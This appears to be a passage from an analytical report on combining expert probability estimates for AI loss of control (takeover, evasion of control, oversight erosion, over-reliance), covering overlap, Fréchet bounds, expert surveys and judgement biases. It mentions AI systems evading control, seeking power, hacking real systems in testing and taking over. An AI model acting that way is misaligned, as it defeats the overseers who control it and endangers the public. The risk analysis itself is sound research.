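Takeover again drops out of the calculation, so the three-event formula is enough. The single probabilities add up to 20 + 30 + 40 = 90%, and the pairwise overlaps add up to 13 + 15 + 24 = 52%. Subtracting the overlaps and adding back the 13% probability that all three events happen gives a 90 − 52 + 13 = 51% probability that at least one happens.

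Adding the four figures therefore overstates the chance of at least one by 44 percentage points, and assuming independence overstates it by 17 points. A reader who saw 95% would think some kind of loss of control was almost certain, when the same judgements imply roughly even odds.

The overlaps in the example are large. Erosion happens in 24 of the 40 futures with over-reliance (60%), but in only 6 of the 60 without it (10%). Someone who thinks over-reliance has less effect on oversight would choose a smaller overlap and usually get an answer above 51%.

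Adding the four probabilities gives at most four times the probability that at least one kind of loss of control occurs, because none of the four can exceed that probability. This error is modest compared with the fiftyfold disagreement between an expert who says 1% and another who says 50%, and it is much easier to fix.

### Why independence is not a safe default

Assuming the events are independent fixes the size of every overlap, so it is not a neutral choice when nobody knows how they are related. In the example, this assumption makes the chance of at least one event too high and the chance of several together too low. The table leaves out takeover, which is a subset of evasion.

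| Of evasion, erosion and over-reliance | If the three were independent | Possible range from the single figures | With the overlaps in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one happens | 66% | 40% to 90% | 51% |
| At least two happen | 21% | 0% to 45% | 26% |
| All three happen | 2.4% | 0% to 20% | 13% |

The last row may matter most to a government, because a serious evasion is harder to deal with if nobody is checking the systems and the country can't run its hospitals without them. Assuming independence makes this combination look less than a fifth as likely as it is in the example. The error can be far larger for rare events. If three events each have a 1% chance and are independent, the chance of all three is one in a million. If they always happen together, it is 1%, which is 10,000 times higher.

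Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that this error makes backup systems look more reliable than they are. Suppose a laboratory has three safeguards that each fail 1% of the time. It may expect all three to almost never fail together, but if they all use the same AI model, they could be little better than a single safeguard.

Ferson and colleagues give narrower bounds for cases where people know the direction of the dependence but not its size. If evasion and erosion are at least as likely to occur together as independent events would be, the chance of at least one of them lies between 30% and 44%, where the ordinary bounds would allow up to 50%. If over-reliance also tends to occur alongside the other two, the range for all three is 40% to 66%. So an expert who is confident only that the dangers tend to occur together can rule out values from 67% to 90%. That confidence needs justification,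 though, and OpenAI's stricter monitoring after the incident gives some reason to doubt it.

When no assumption about dependence is defensible, *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) recommends Fréchet-type bounds. The method keeps the single probabilities fixed, considers every set of overlaps consistent with them, and gives the lowest and highest results. This avoids unsupported assumptions, but the range may be too wide to be useful. Bhardwaj and colleagues found the same problem with chains of AI agents. If four agents each fail more than a quarter of the time, the bounds can't guarantee that the whole chain ever works.

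Measuring which agents failed together narrowed the range. In one four-stage chain, adding more of these measurements made it about 86% narrower. This was possible because the agents could be run thousands of times. The next ten years will happen only once, so for loss of control, information about the overlaps has to come mostly from expert judgement.

Adding probabilities works well when each one is tiny and the events are close to independent, as with many kinds of rare accident, because the overlaps are then even smaller. Probabilities of 20%, 30% and 40% are much too large to add this way.

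### Adding, averaging and ranking

Overlap does no harm when each figure is used on its own. A health minister worried about hospitals that can't work without AI can use the 40% for over-reliance, even though some of those futures also contain an evasion. Overlap causes problems when somebody combines or compares the figures.

Averaging the likelihoods is no better than adding them. The average for evasion, erosion and over-reliance is 30%, and including takeover lowers it to about 24%, although the risk has not fallen. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for AI developers and regulators that avoids this problem. The method lets risk categories overlap by design, and takes the maximum across scenarios instead of an average. For probabilities, the maximum is the lower Fréchet bound on the chance of at least one event, so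 it never double counts, but it can leave out a good deal of risk. In the example it gives 40%, when the chance of at least one event is 51%.

Wisakanto and colleagues also ask for estimates in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. The wrong answer of 95% and the right answer of 51% would both fall in the band from 10% to 100%. Double counting matters less when the estimates are this rough, but such a band would also hide differences that many governments would care about.

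Ranked by probability, over-reliance comes first of the four notions and takeover last. Takeover is defined as a part of evasion, so it could never rank above evasion, however worried the experts were. The ranking is also a poor guide to how much each notion adds to the chance of at least one event. Over-reliance has a probability of 40%, but if it disappeared and nothing else changed, that chance would fall by only 14 percentage points, from 51% to 37%. If over-reliance is a cause of erosion, the chance would fall further.

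### Figures that cannot be combined

So far, all four figures have used the same time horizon and consistent thresholds. Published estimates may not, and in that case even knowing exactly how the categories overlap is not enough to combine the estimates correctly.

Thresholds for loss of control vary widely. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) counts any unauthorised action by an AI agent that has an observable effect on the outside world, unless a safeguard interrupts it. A blocked attempt would still be active evasion. The OpenAI incident easily meets the paper's definition, yet Booth reports that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose it, because laws in California and New York require disclosure only of incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage to property.

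Suppose one group of forecasters estimates the probability of evasion using the legal threshold, and another estimates the probability of erosion using a very low one, such as a single office that stops checking its software. The formulas still produce an answer, but it is the probability of either a billion-dollar disaster or one office neglecting its checks, which is not a useful thing to know. A low threshold for one notion can also determine almost all of the combined probability. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models hacked real systems during testing. If such cases count as evasion, another one next year is close to certain, so the chance of at least one of the four notions is also close to 100%, regardless of the estimate for takeover.

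Forecasts with different end dates are also hard to combine. Suppose evasion has a 20% chance by 2030 and erosion a 30% chance by 2050. The chance of erosion by 2030 could be anything from zero to 30%, so the chance of at least one by then is between 20% and 50%. The chance of evasion by 2050 could be anything from 20% to 100%, so the chance of at least one by that date is between 30% and 100%. Nesting can also fail, because a takeover in 2045 need not involve any evasion before 2030. The simplest remedy is to ask the forecasters for both figures by the same date.

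## What have experts said when asked about AI risks one category at a time?

In late 2025, 272 experts gave separate probabilities for 24 kinds of risk from AI. Several of these are close to takeover, active evasion, oversight erosion or over-reliance, though none matches exactly. The results are therefore a good test of what readers can and can't do with separate estimates.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) collected the estimates with the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. 214 experts completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. For each risk, they divided 100% of the probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to late 2030. They did this once for a business-as-usual scenario,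 in which nobody adds new safeguards aimed at AI, and once for a scenario in which governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

### Five categories close to loss of control

"Misalignment" covers AI systems that act against the goals of their designers or users, and that may seek power or copy themselves. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities that could cause mass harm, such as deception, cyberattack and self-proliferation. "Governance failure" means that regulation and oversight fall behind AI development, so it concerns public institutions more than individual officials who stop reviewing software's decisions. "Loss of human agency" means that people hand key decisions to AI and become less able to shape their own lives. "Overreliance and unsafe use" ranges from emotional dependence on a chatbot to trusting one in a medical emergency.

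| Category | Closest notion | Experts in the field | Catastrophe by late 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Takeover, active evasion | 125 | About 17% | 9% |
| Dangerous capabilities | Active evasion | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Governance failure | Oversight erosion | 155 | About 14% | 5% to 10% |
| Loss of human agency | Oversight erosion, over-reliance | 127 | Above 5% | 5% to 10% |
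| Overreliance and unsafe use | Over-reliance | 111 | Above 5% | 5% to 10% |

Saeri and colleagues report that mitigations lower the figure for misalignment by 8 points to 9%, which implies about 17% without them. The 14% for governance failure comes from the trade publication PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* (2026). It is consistent with the 14–17% range that Saeri and colleagues give for governance failure and competitive dynamics together. Their text has no single figure for loss of human agency or over-reliance, but both were between 5% and 10% with mitigations, since all 24 categories stayed at 5% or more and neither was among the five that stayed above 10%.

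Even the most precise estimate is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, and the estimate for misalignment lies at its lower edge. The interval describes uncertainty about the average, not the spread of individual answers, so it understates how much the experts disagreed. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, and listed misalignment and dangerous capabilities among the risks with more disagreement. Some experts thought misalignment implausible with current kinds of AI, while others thought it unlikely but potentially "rapidly catastrophic". An average of 17% could come from a group in which everybody says 17%, or from one in which a third say 45% and the rest say 3%, and a government might respond quite differently to each.

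The comparison between the two scenarios has a similar weakness. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies. The experts also answered before the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, and one doubted that AI tools could yet form their own goals.

### Eighteen risks at 10% or more

*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the website for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's study, lists as its first takeaway that 18 of the 24 categories had an estimated probability of catastrophe of at least 10% under business as usual. Adding those 18 probabilities gives at least 180%, and including the other six categories brings the sum to at least 210%.

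The mistake that gives 210% is easy to notice because no probability can exceed 100%. Assuming independence is more misleading because it gives an answer that looks like a probability. If each of the 18 catastrophes had a 10% chance and they were all independent, the chance that none happens would be 0.9^18, or about 15%, so the chance of at least one would be about 85%. Several of the categories are well above 10%, which would make the result higher still.

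The study does not support that figure either. The Fréchet bounds allow anything from 21.5%, the largest single probability, to 100%. In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to infer that the experts think at least one catastrophe is highly probable. They write that "this joint probability was not assessed" and that catastrophic outcomes are likely to be correlated. (By "joint probability" they mean here the chance of at least one.)

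For some decisions, the lower bound is enough. Saeri and colleagues argue that many frameworks for governing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. If a government accepts both this standard and the experts' figures, the risk from dangerous capabilities alone exceeds the limit by a wide margin, so the overlaps don't affect the decision.

### Overlap in the definitions

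Much of the overlap comes from the wording of the categories. The definition of dangerous capabilities includes mass harm by misaligned AI systems, and the definition of misalignment includes systems that use dangerous capabilities to seek power. An AI system that deceives its developers and seizes power therefore belongs under both. The chance of at least one of the two kinds of catastrophe would be 21.5% if every misalignment catastrophe fell under both categories, and about 38.5% if none did.

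Experts put the probability of catastrophe from a third category, weapons and cyberattacks, at 21.0%. This category covers people who deliberately use AI to cause harm. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both this category and dangerous capabilities. The probabilities for the three categories add up to almost 60%, but the chance of at least one of these catastrophes could be as low as 21.5%.

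Governance failure overlaps with other categories because it is mainly a cause. PPC Land describes the harm in this category as a direct consequence of institutional inaction, but weak regulation rarely kills a million people unless something else also goes wrong, such as a cyberattack or a misaligned system that nobody was required to test. Most governance failure catastrophes would therefore also belong in another category. Competitive dynamics, at 16.6%, overlaps in the same way. It covers AI developers or states that race each other and release unsafe systems as a result.

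Saeri and colleagues describe the categories in two conflicting ways. In the supplementary materials, they write that the taxonomy's creators designed the categories to be mutually exclusive, and that this was important because experts needed to rate clearly distinct risks. The category definitions better fit the description in a footnote to the main text, where they write that the creators put each risk in its single most relevant category but did not treat the categories as mutually exclusive.

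The taxonomy began as a way to sort 1,725 risks that other researchers had described in 74 frameworks, and it's reasonable to put each description under one heading for that purpose. But the experts were estimating what might happen in the next five years, and a race between companies, a misaligned system and a failure to regulate either could all happen in that time. The study lists among its limitations that some risks overlap or interact but the taxonomy "forced distinct labels".

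### Different experts for different risks

Experts gave probabilities only for risks in which they had relevant knowledge. The number of experts per category ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, and the average expert claimed expertise in eight or nine of the 24 categories. Of the 272 experts, 125 covered misalignment and 120 covered dangerous capabilities. These two groups must have shared many members, although the counts alone don't guarantee any overlap, because they add up to less than 272.

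This is a problem because the formulas for combining probabilities apply to one person's beliefs, or to averages over one group. Suppose pessimists rate takeover at 20% and a separate group of optimists rates evasion at 5%. Each expert may be consistent, but the two averages can't both be right if every takeover involves evasion. Strictly, even the lower bound of 21.5% applies only to the views of the people who rated dangerous capabilities.

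The design is useful because a specialist in environmental harm may know little about deceptive AI systems. It also reduced the number of questions for each expert. But Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be particularly worried about their own fields, and that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. If so, all 24 figures could be too high, and adding them would combine the overestimates. Differences between categories could also partly reflect differences between the people who rated them.

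The study's data are public, so researchers could check whether the experts who rated both misalignment and dangerous capabilities gave consistent answers. They still could not learn how likely those experts think the two catastrophes are to happen together, because the study did not include that question.

Everybody did answer one question about all 24 risks, choosing the three that concerned them most. Over-reliance ranked eighth on this question but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may notice some risks outside their own fields more than others, or may care about harms that the severity scale doesn't fully capture.

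The second explanation would also apply to oversight erosion. According to the study, experts may find it easier to imagine catastrophic harm from a security risk than from gradual social change. The scale does include damage to rights and democratic norms, but its clearest thresholds are numbers of deaths and dollars. If a government slowly loses the ability to check its own software, it may be years before anyone can count the resulting deaths or financial losses. The 2030 horizon is also short for such a gradual process.

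### What counted as a catastrophe

The highest level of the severity scale includes more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, an existential threat to humanity, and global democratic collapse. A takeover would qualify, but so would a series of very expensive software failures. The 17% for misalignment is therefore not a probability of takeover. One summary of experts' comments includes a warning that even non-catastrophic misalignment could cost billions of dollars across many AI agents. With enough agents, those losses could exceed $100 billion without any system gaining power over anyone.

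Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already caused more damage than that each year. They acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equally severe, and that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. However, the scale let experts compare very different risks in one survey.

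The choice of measure also affects the ranking. Dangerous capabilities and false information scored almost the same on average severity, at 3.49 and 3.44 out of 5, but their probabilities of catastrophe were much further apart, at 21.5% and 12.8%. A government that wanted to prevent ordinary harm and one that wanted to prevent disasters could reasonably use the same study to set different priorities.

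### An earlier survey with separate scenarios

A smaller survey in August 2020 went further to keep its categories apart. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance and received 75 responses. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had already led to an existential catastrophe, and then to estimate the probability of each of five scenarios:

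- a single AI system hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world ("Superintelligence");
- several AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, cause humans to become extinct or permanently lose all influence over the future;
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence;
- developments in AI make a war between humans much worse;
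- somebody intentionally misuses AI.

There was also an option for other scenarios. The first three scenarios are forms of takeover, though the third happens gradually and has a lot in common with oversight erosion.

The wording removed some overlaps. The scenario about easy-to-measure goals excluded any case in which either of the first two scenarios also occurred, and the misuse scenario excluded wars that would not have happened without AI. But respondents had no instructions on how to treat a future in which, for example, an AI-fuelled war gives one hostile system the chance to take over. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett later acknowledged that they had not fully separated the scenarios.

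Respondents also interpreted the catastrophe in different ways. Suppose nobody builds advanced AI by 2050, and a nuclear war that such AI could have prevented then destroys civilisation. The survey's designers meant to include this case, because different decisions about AI could have avoided it. One respondent remembered being unsure whether to count such cases, and the designers agreed that they should have made this clear.

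The median estimates for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. Most of the scenarios that respondents described under "other" had no public write-up at the time. Some were variations on the three takeover scenarios, so a few respondents may have put under "other" what their colleagues put under a named scenario. Exclusive categories still need an "other" option to add up to the whole, because any list of scenarios will leave some out. The 24 categories in the Delphi study don't include one.

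Category figures can also fail to add up for a reason unrelated to overlap. In this survey, the medians for the three takeover scenarios add up to at most 37.5%, but the median of respondents' own totals for those scenarios was 50%. For example, if three researchers each give 90% to a different scenario and 5% to each of the other two, each researcher's total is 100%, but the median for each scenario is 5%, so the medians add up to only 15%. Averages don't have this problem if the same people answer every question, and the averages in this survey do add up to roughly 100%. An assessment that publishes only the median for each category may therefore lead readers to underestimate the total, even if the categories don't overlap.

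Because the survey asked respondents to assume a catastrophe, it doesn't measure how likely one is. A respondent who gave the three takeover scenarios a combined 50% might have put the overall chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 2%, which makes takeover a 1% risk, or at 60%, which makes it 30%. Respondents also had little confidence in their breakdowns, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, and at least one respondent gave each scenario 70% or more.

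### A breakdown that adds up

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI models with human feedback, published his estimates in 2023 in *My views on "doom"*. He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, and the probability that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 20%. These outcomes overlap, so he split the second figure into 11% for deaths caused by a takeover and 9% for deaths from other causes, such as a more destructive war. He gave another 15% to other ways of irreversibly spoiling humanity's future, such as a permanent dystopia. His total was 22 + 9 + 15 = 46%.

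Christiano included in each new category only the futures that the earlier ones had left out, and his total was 46%. Adding the headline figures of 22% for takeover, 20% for mass death and 15% for everything else would give 57%, because it would count every deadly takeover twice. The order of the categories affects the size of the parts but not the total. If he had started with mass death, the parts would have been 20% for mass death, 11% for takeover without mass death and 15% for everything else. Takeover would then have appeared half as likely, although his beliefs were the same. A reader of such a breakdown therefore needs to know which futures each category leaves out.

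The time horizons of the two figures don't quite match. The 46% is supposed to cover only the ten years after powerful AI arrives, while the 22% includes 7% for a takeover further in the future by AI systems that earlier AI systems had built. This mismatch is probably a small part of the uncertainty, since Christiano warned that the numbers were rough and that he might give noticeably different ones on another day.

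His recent statements are more alarming but harder to use in a calculation. In September 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In November, he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (*'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia, 2026). It's unclear whether "high" is a larger probability than "meaningful", or whether both statements describe the same event. Neither statement can be compared directly with the 22%, which had no calendar date. Three years is a much shorter period than the earlier estimate seemed to cover, so he has probably become considerably more worried, but we can't tell by how much.

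Surveys about policy are even less informative about which danger people have in mind. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could hold that view mainly because of takeover, cyberattacks or unemployment.

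### Forecasts by size of harm

Another approach is to define events by how much harm they do, whatever the cause. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked questions of this kind to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of accurate predictions. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

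An event that meets this threshold in several ways still counts only once. But the answer doesn't show what to prevent. Forecasters most often expected cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. An infrastructure failure of that kind might result from over-reliance or be an ordinary software fault.

If such an event happens by 2050, the experts gave a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying this by 62% gives roughly 15% by 2031, although multiplying two medians is only approximate. This is lower than the Delphi study's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone, even though the event required far fewer deaths and could involve any type of AI risk. Some of the difference may come from the questions, because the Delphi scale also counts harms to democracy and privacy, and its experts may have included losses that build up over several years. The Delphi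 panel may also have been more pessimistic. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Assuming slow AI progress, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe of this kind at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. Assuming rapid progress, the figures were 1% and 10%. The median estimate for such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, also assuming rapid progress, was 15%.

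Because these last two events are nested, the Forecasting Research Institute could calculate the share of the total risk that each expert attributed to AI. The median share was about 67%. With slow progress, it was roughly 30%. Forecasters who gave high shares argued that AI is becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others considered the dangers unrelated to AI substantial. If AI helps a terrorist group develop a virus, people who agree about the chance of the pandemic may still disagree about whether to count it as AI-related.

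Precise definitions can exclude events that seem relevant. The panel also estimated when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released both models.

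A definition of catastrophe based on deaths could exclude much of what people fear about loss of control. Under the 10% threshold, a takeover that left nearly everybody alive but powerless would not count as a catastrophe, but an AI-assisted pandemic would, even if humans kept full control of every AI system. Christiano estimated in 2023 that the chance of an AI takeover was 22%, and that the chance of one in which most humans die was 11%. A question about mass death might therefore miss up to half of the takeover risk he estimated, and none of the questions in the published highlights is directly about takeover.

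## Does splitting a risk into parts change the total people give?

Splitting a risk into kinds usually raises the total probability that people give it, even when the kinds don't overlap. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s, and there are signs of it in a large survey of AI researchers. With separate likelihoods for takeover, active evasion, oversight erosion and over-reliance, readers might therefore count some futures twice, and the estimates might also be higher because people were asked for them one at a time.

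### Judging descriptions

In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, people estimated how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. On average they gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, which adds up to 73%. People who answered one question about natural causes as a whole gave 58%. The three categories were exclusive, so overlap can't explain the gap of 15 percentage points.

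Tversky and Koehler's explanation, in *Support Theory* (1994), is that people judge descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can lead to different judgements. Each description has some amount of "support", meaning roughly how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability of A rather than B is A's share of the total support:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

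Suppose "AI causes a disaster" has a support of 1 and "AI causes no disaster" has a support of 4. The judged probability of disaster is then 1/5, or 20%. Naming takeovers, cyberattacks and infrastructure failures in the question may remind people of dangers they had forgotten and raise the support for disaster to 2. The judged probability then rises to 2/6, or 33%, although the event is the same. Listing ways things could go well has the opposite effect. If it doubles the support for "no disaster" to 8, the original 20% falls to 1/9, or 11%.

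According to the theory, the probabilities people give for an event and its opposite add up to 100%, but the total exceeds 100% when they judge three or more possibilities separately. An expert could therefore give 10% for takeover and 90% for no takeover, yet give figures for ten kinds of takeover that add up to 25%. The excess is smaller when people estimate frequencies, so it may help to ask, "In how many of 100 possible futures does this happen?"

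### Causes missing from the list

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found a related effect using fault trees, which are diagrams that break a failure down into its possible causes. Their tree covered the reasons a car might not start. The full version had six named branches, such as the battery and the ignition system, and a seventh for all other problems. Some people saw a version without three of the named branches. Based on the answers to the full tree, they should have put about 47% under "all other problems", but they put only 14% there and gave the rest of the missing probability to the remaining named branches. In another test, people judged a branch to be more important when it was split in two.

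Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons. People might not think of the missing causes, might be unsure which heading a cause belongs under, or might trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Russo and Kolzow concluded that failing to think of missing causes is a broad threat to likelihood estimates, and that confusion about headings can add to it.

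This matters for AI because nobody has a complete list of the ways people could lose control of it. In the 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers, the median for "other scenarios" was 20%, higher than for any of the five named scenarios. The fault-tree results suggest that even this could have been too low, because an "other" option completes the list without prompting people to think of what belongs there.

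### Drift towards equal shares

The number of items on a list can also affect people's estimates. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich showed this in 2003 with questions about the weather. When they asked how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the next week, people tended to think of two possibilities, and their answers shifted towards one half. When they asked how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, people thought of seven possibilities, and their answers shifted towards one seventh.

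Fox and Robert Clemen call this partition dependence in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). They suggest that people start by giving every listed possibility the same probability and then don't adjust far enough towards what they believe. Across five studies, people who knew more about the subject showed less bias, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed some. Fox and Clemen also found that the usual explanations for the fault-tree results, such as forgotten causes and unclear headings, could not fully account for the bias.

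A simple model treats each answer as a weighted average of the person's belief and an equal share. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a model of this type. Suppose an expert believes that the chance of losing control of AI is 10%, and that the equal share has a weight of 30%. (Both numbers are invented, and the kinds of loss of control are exclusive here.)

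| Categories in the question | Equal share for loss of control | Expert's total for loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, or none | 50% | 22% |
| Four kinds of loss of control, or none | 80% | 31% |
| Loss of control, or four kinds of future without it | 20% | 13% |

The first total, for example, is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50% = 22%. All three totals are too high, including the one from the plain yes-or-no question, because the equal share is above 10% in every row. Four separate yes-or-no questions would give an even higher total. If the expert believes each kind has a 2.5% chance, each answer is 16.75% and the four add up to 67%.

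The real effect may be weaker than in this example. *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (Espinosa, 2025) describes a replication by Ding and Feldman of four of the 2003 studies, with 603 participants in the United States. Ding and Feldman found partition dependence in most of the scenarios. But seven of their eleven estimated effects were smaller than the originals, though in the same direction, and two could not be distinguished from zero.

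This bias towards equal shares could easily affect surveys about AI. In the Delphi study of 24 risks, experts divided 100% among five levels of harm, so an equal share for catastrophe would be 20%. The two highest estimates for catastrophe were 21.5% and 21.0%. That could be a coincidence, and most of the other estimates were well below 20%, but a scale with more levels of mild harm might have produced lower estimates. In the 2020 survey, the medians for the five named scenarios were nearly equal. The bias would produce that pattern, but so would researchers really having no idea which scenario was most likely.

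### When a part gets a higher estimate than the whole

The most direct evidence about AI comes from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). The survey randomly gave respondents one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first asked for the probability that "future AI advances" would cause this outcome, and the second asked the same about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third repeated the first but added a limit of 100 years.

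| Cause in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Human extinction caused by people's inability to control AI is one kind of human extinction caused by AI advances. Another would be a devastating war that people start using AI they fully control. Extinction from loss of control therefore can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, yet its median was twice as high. No individual respondent was inconsistent, since each saw only one version of the question. But random assignment should give groups with similar beliefs, so the answers as a whole look inconsistent.

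The medians exaggerate the difference. People tend to give round numbers, so a small shift in a group's answers can move its median from 5% to 10%. The shares who gave at least 10% differed by only about four percentage points, and a gap that large between groups of this size would arise by chance roughly one time in ten. But the gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The 2022 survey had the same two medians, and means of 15.7% and 20.5%, though its groups were much smaller (149 and 162 people).

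The wording could explain the gap without the bias that Tversky and Koehler describe. "Future advanced AI systems" implies that such systems will exist, whereas "future AI advances" could mean modest improvements. Some respondents may also have read the second question as asking how likely extinction is if people can't control advanced AI. That probability could reasonably be higher than the chance of extinction from AI overall. Or the phrase about control may have brought a particular scenario to mind and made extinction seem more likely, as support theory would predict. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

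The version with the 100-year limit also covers only part of the total risk, and its answers were lower, as they should be, in both the mean and the share of people giving at least 10%. Respondents could evidently allow for a narrower question in that case. A time limit doesn't suggest a new way for disaster to happen, so this result fits the idea that naming a cause raised the estimates, although the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

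Another question in the same survey gives a larger discrepancy. Almost all respondents also divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The outcomes ranged from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The worst outcome received 9% on average, although it should include nearly everything covered by the direct question about AI advances, which had a mean of 16.2%. Partition dependence would produce a gap in this direction, since an equal share is 20% with five outcomes and 50% with a yes-or-no question. Some respondents may also not have counted disempowerment as extremely bad, or may have expected a catastrophe from less capable AI. Because the same people answered both types of question and the data are public, researchers could check how many gave inconsistent answers.

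AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its survey argues that if some respondents give at least 5% for the next 100 years, and others give at least 5% for a more specific version of the problem, the whole group must put the general risk at 5% or more. These results complicate that inference, which would hold if people never gave a part a higher probability than the whole. The group that answered the general question had a median of 5% anyway, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the inference, but a survey that asked only about the parts would have to rely on it.

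The levels in the table are now three years old, and AI has changed a lot since. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results when the FAQ came out in October 2025. New developments in AI probably affect the gap between the two questions less than they affect the levels, since the gap hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, even though ChatGPT launched in that period.

### Splitting by kind and splitting by step

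Takeover, misuse and AI-fuelled war are different kinds of catastrophe, and any one of them would be enough. But it's also possible to split a single catastrophe into successive steps that must all occur. The probability of the whole is then a product:

P(all steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

Errors in the steps can make the total too low, where errors in kinds tend to make it too high. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used six steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he made public in 2021. He estimated the chance that, by 2070:

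- people will be able to build, at reasonable cost, AI systems capable enough to be dangerous (65%);
- they will have strong incentives to build them (80%);
- safe versions will be much harder to build than versions that seek power in unintended ways but still seem worth using (40%);
- some of these systems will seek power and do enormous damage (65%);
- they will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity (40%);
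- this will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Their product is about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The main objection to such estimates is what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". People are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%, and this caution compounds when the steps are multiplied. If somebody believes that each of six steps has a 90% chance but says 80% to be safe, the total falls from 53% to 26%. People may also judge a later step without fully imagining that the earlier ones have happened. In a world where AI systems have already done enormous damage in pursuit of power, the next step might be much more likely than it seems today. A chain of steps also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Multiplying the steps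 still gives the right total if the conditional probabilities are right and the chain covers every route.

The survey by Grace and colleagues may show the same effect. One group estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Another group estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2116. Occupations are more or less made up of tasks, so the dates should be close. But before giving that estimate, the second group considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about the hardest cases may have led them to give later dates. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, and only the group asked about tasks was told to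 assume that science would continue without major disruption.

Over-reliance, erosion, evasion and takeover could be listed as four kinds of loss of control, or arranged as four steps in a story in which dependence weakens oversight, weak oversight lets a system evade control, and that system takes over. The same experts might therefore give a high total for loss of control from the list and a low probability of takeover from the story. The two figures would be estimates of different things, but a reader could easily mistake the difference between them for a finding about AI.

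### Which estimate is closer to the truth?

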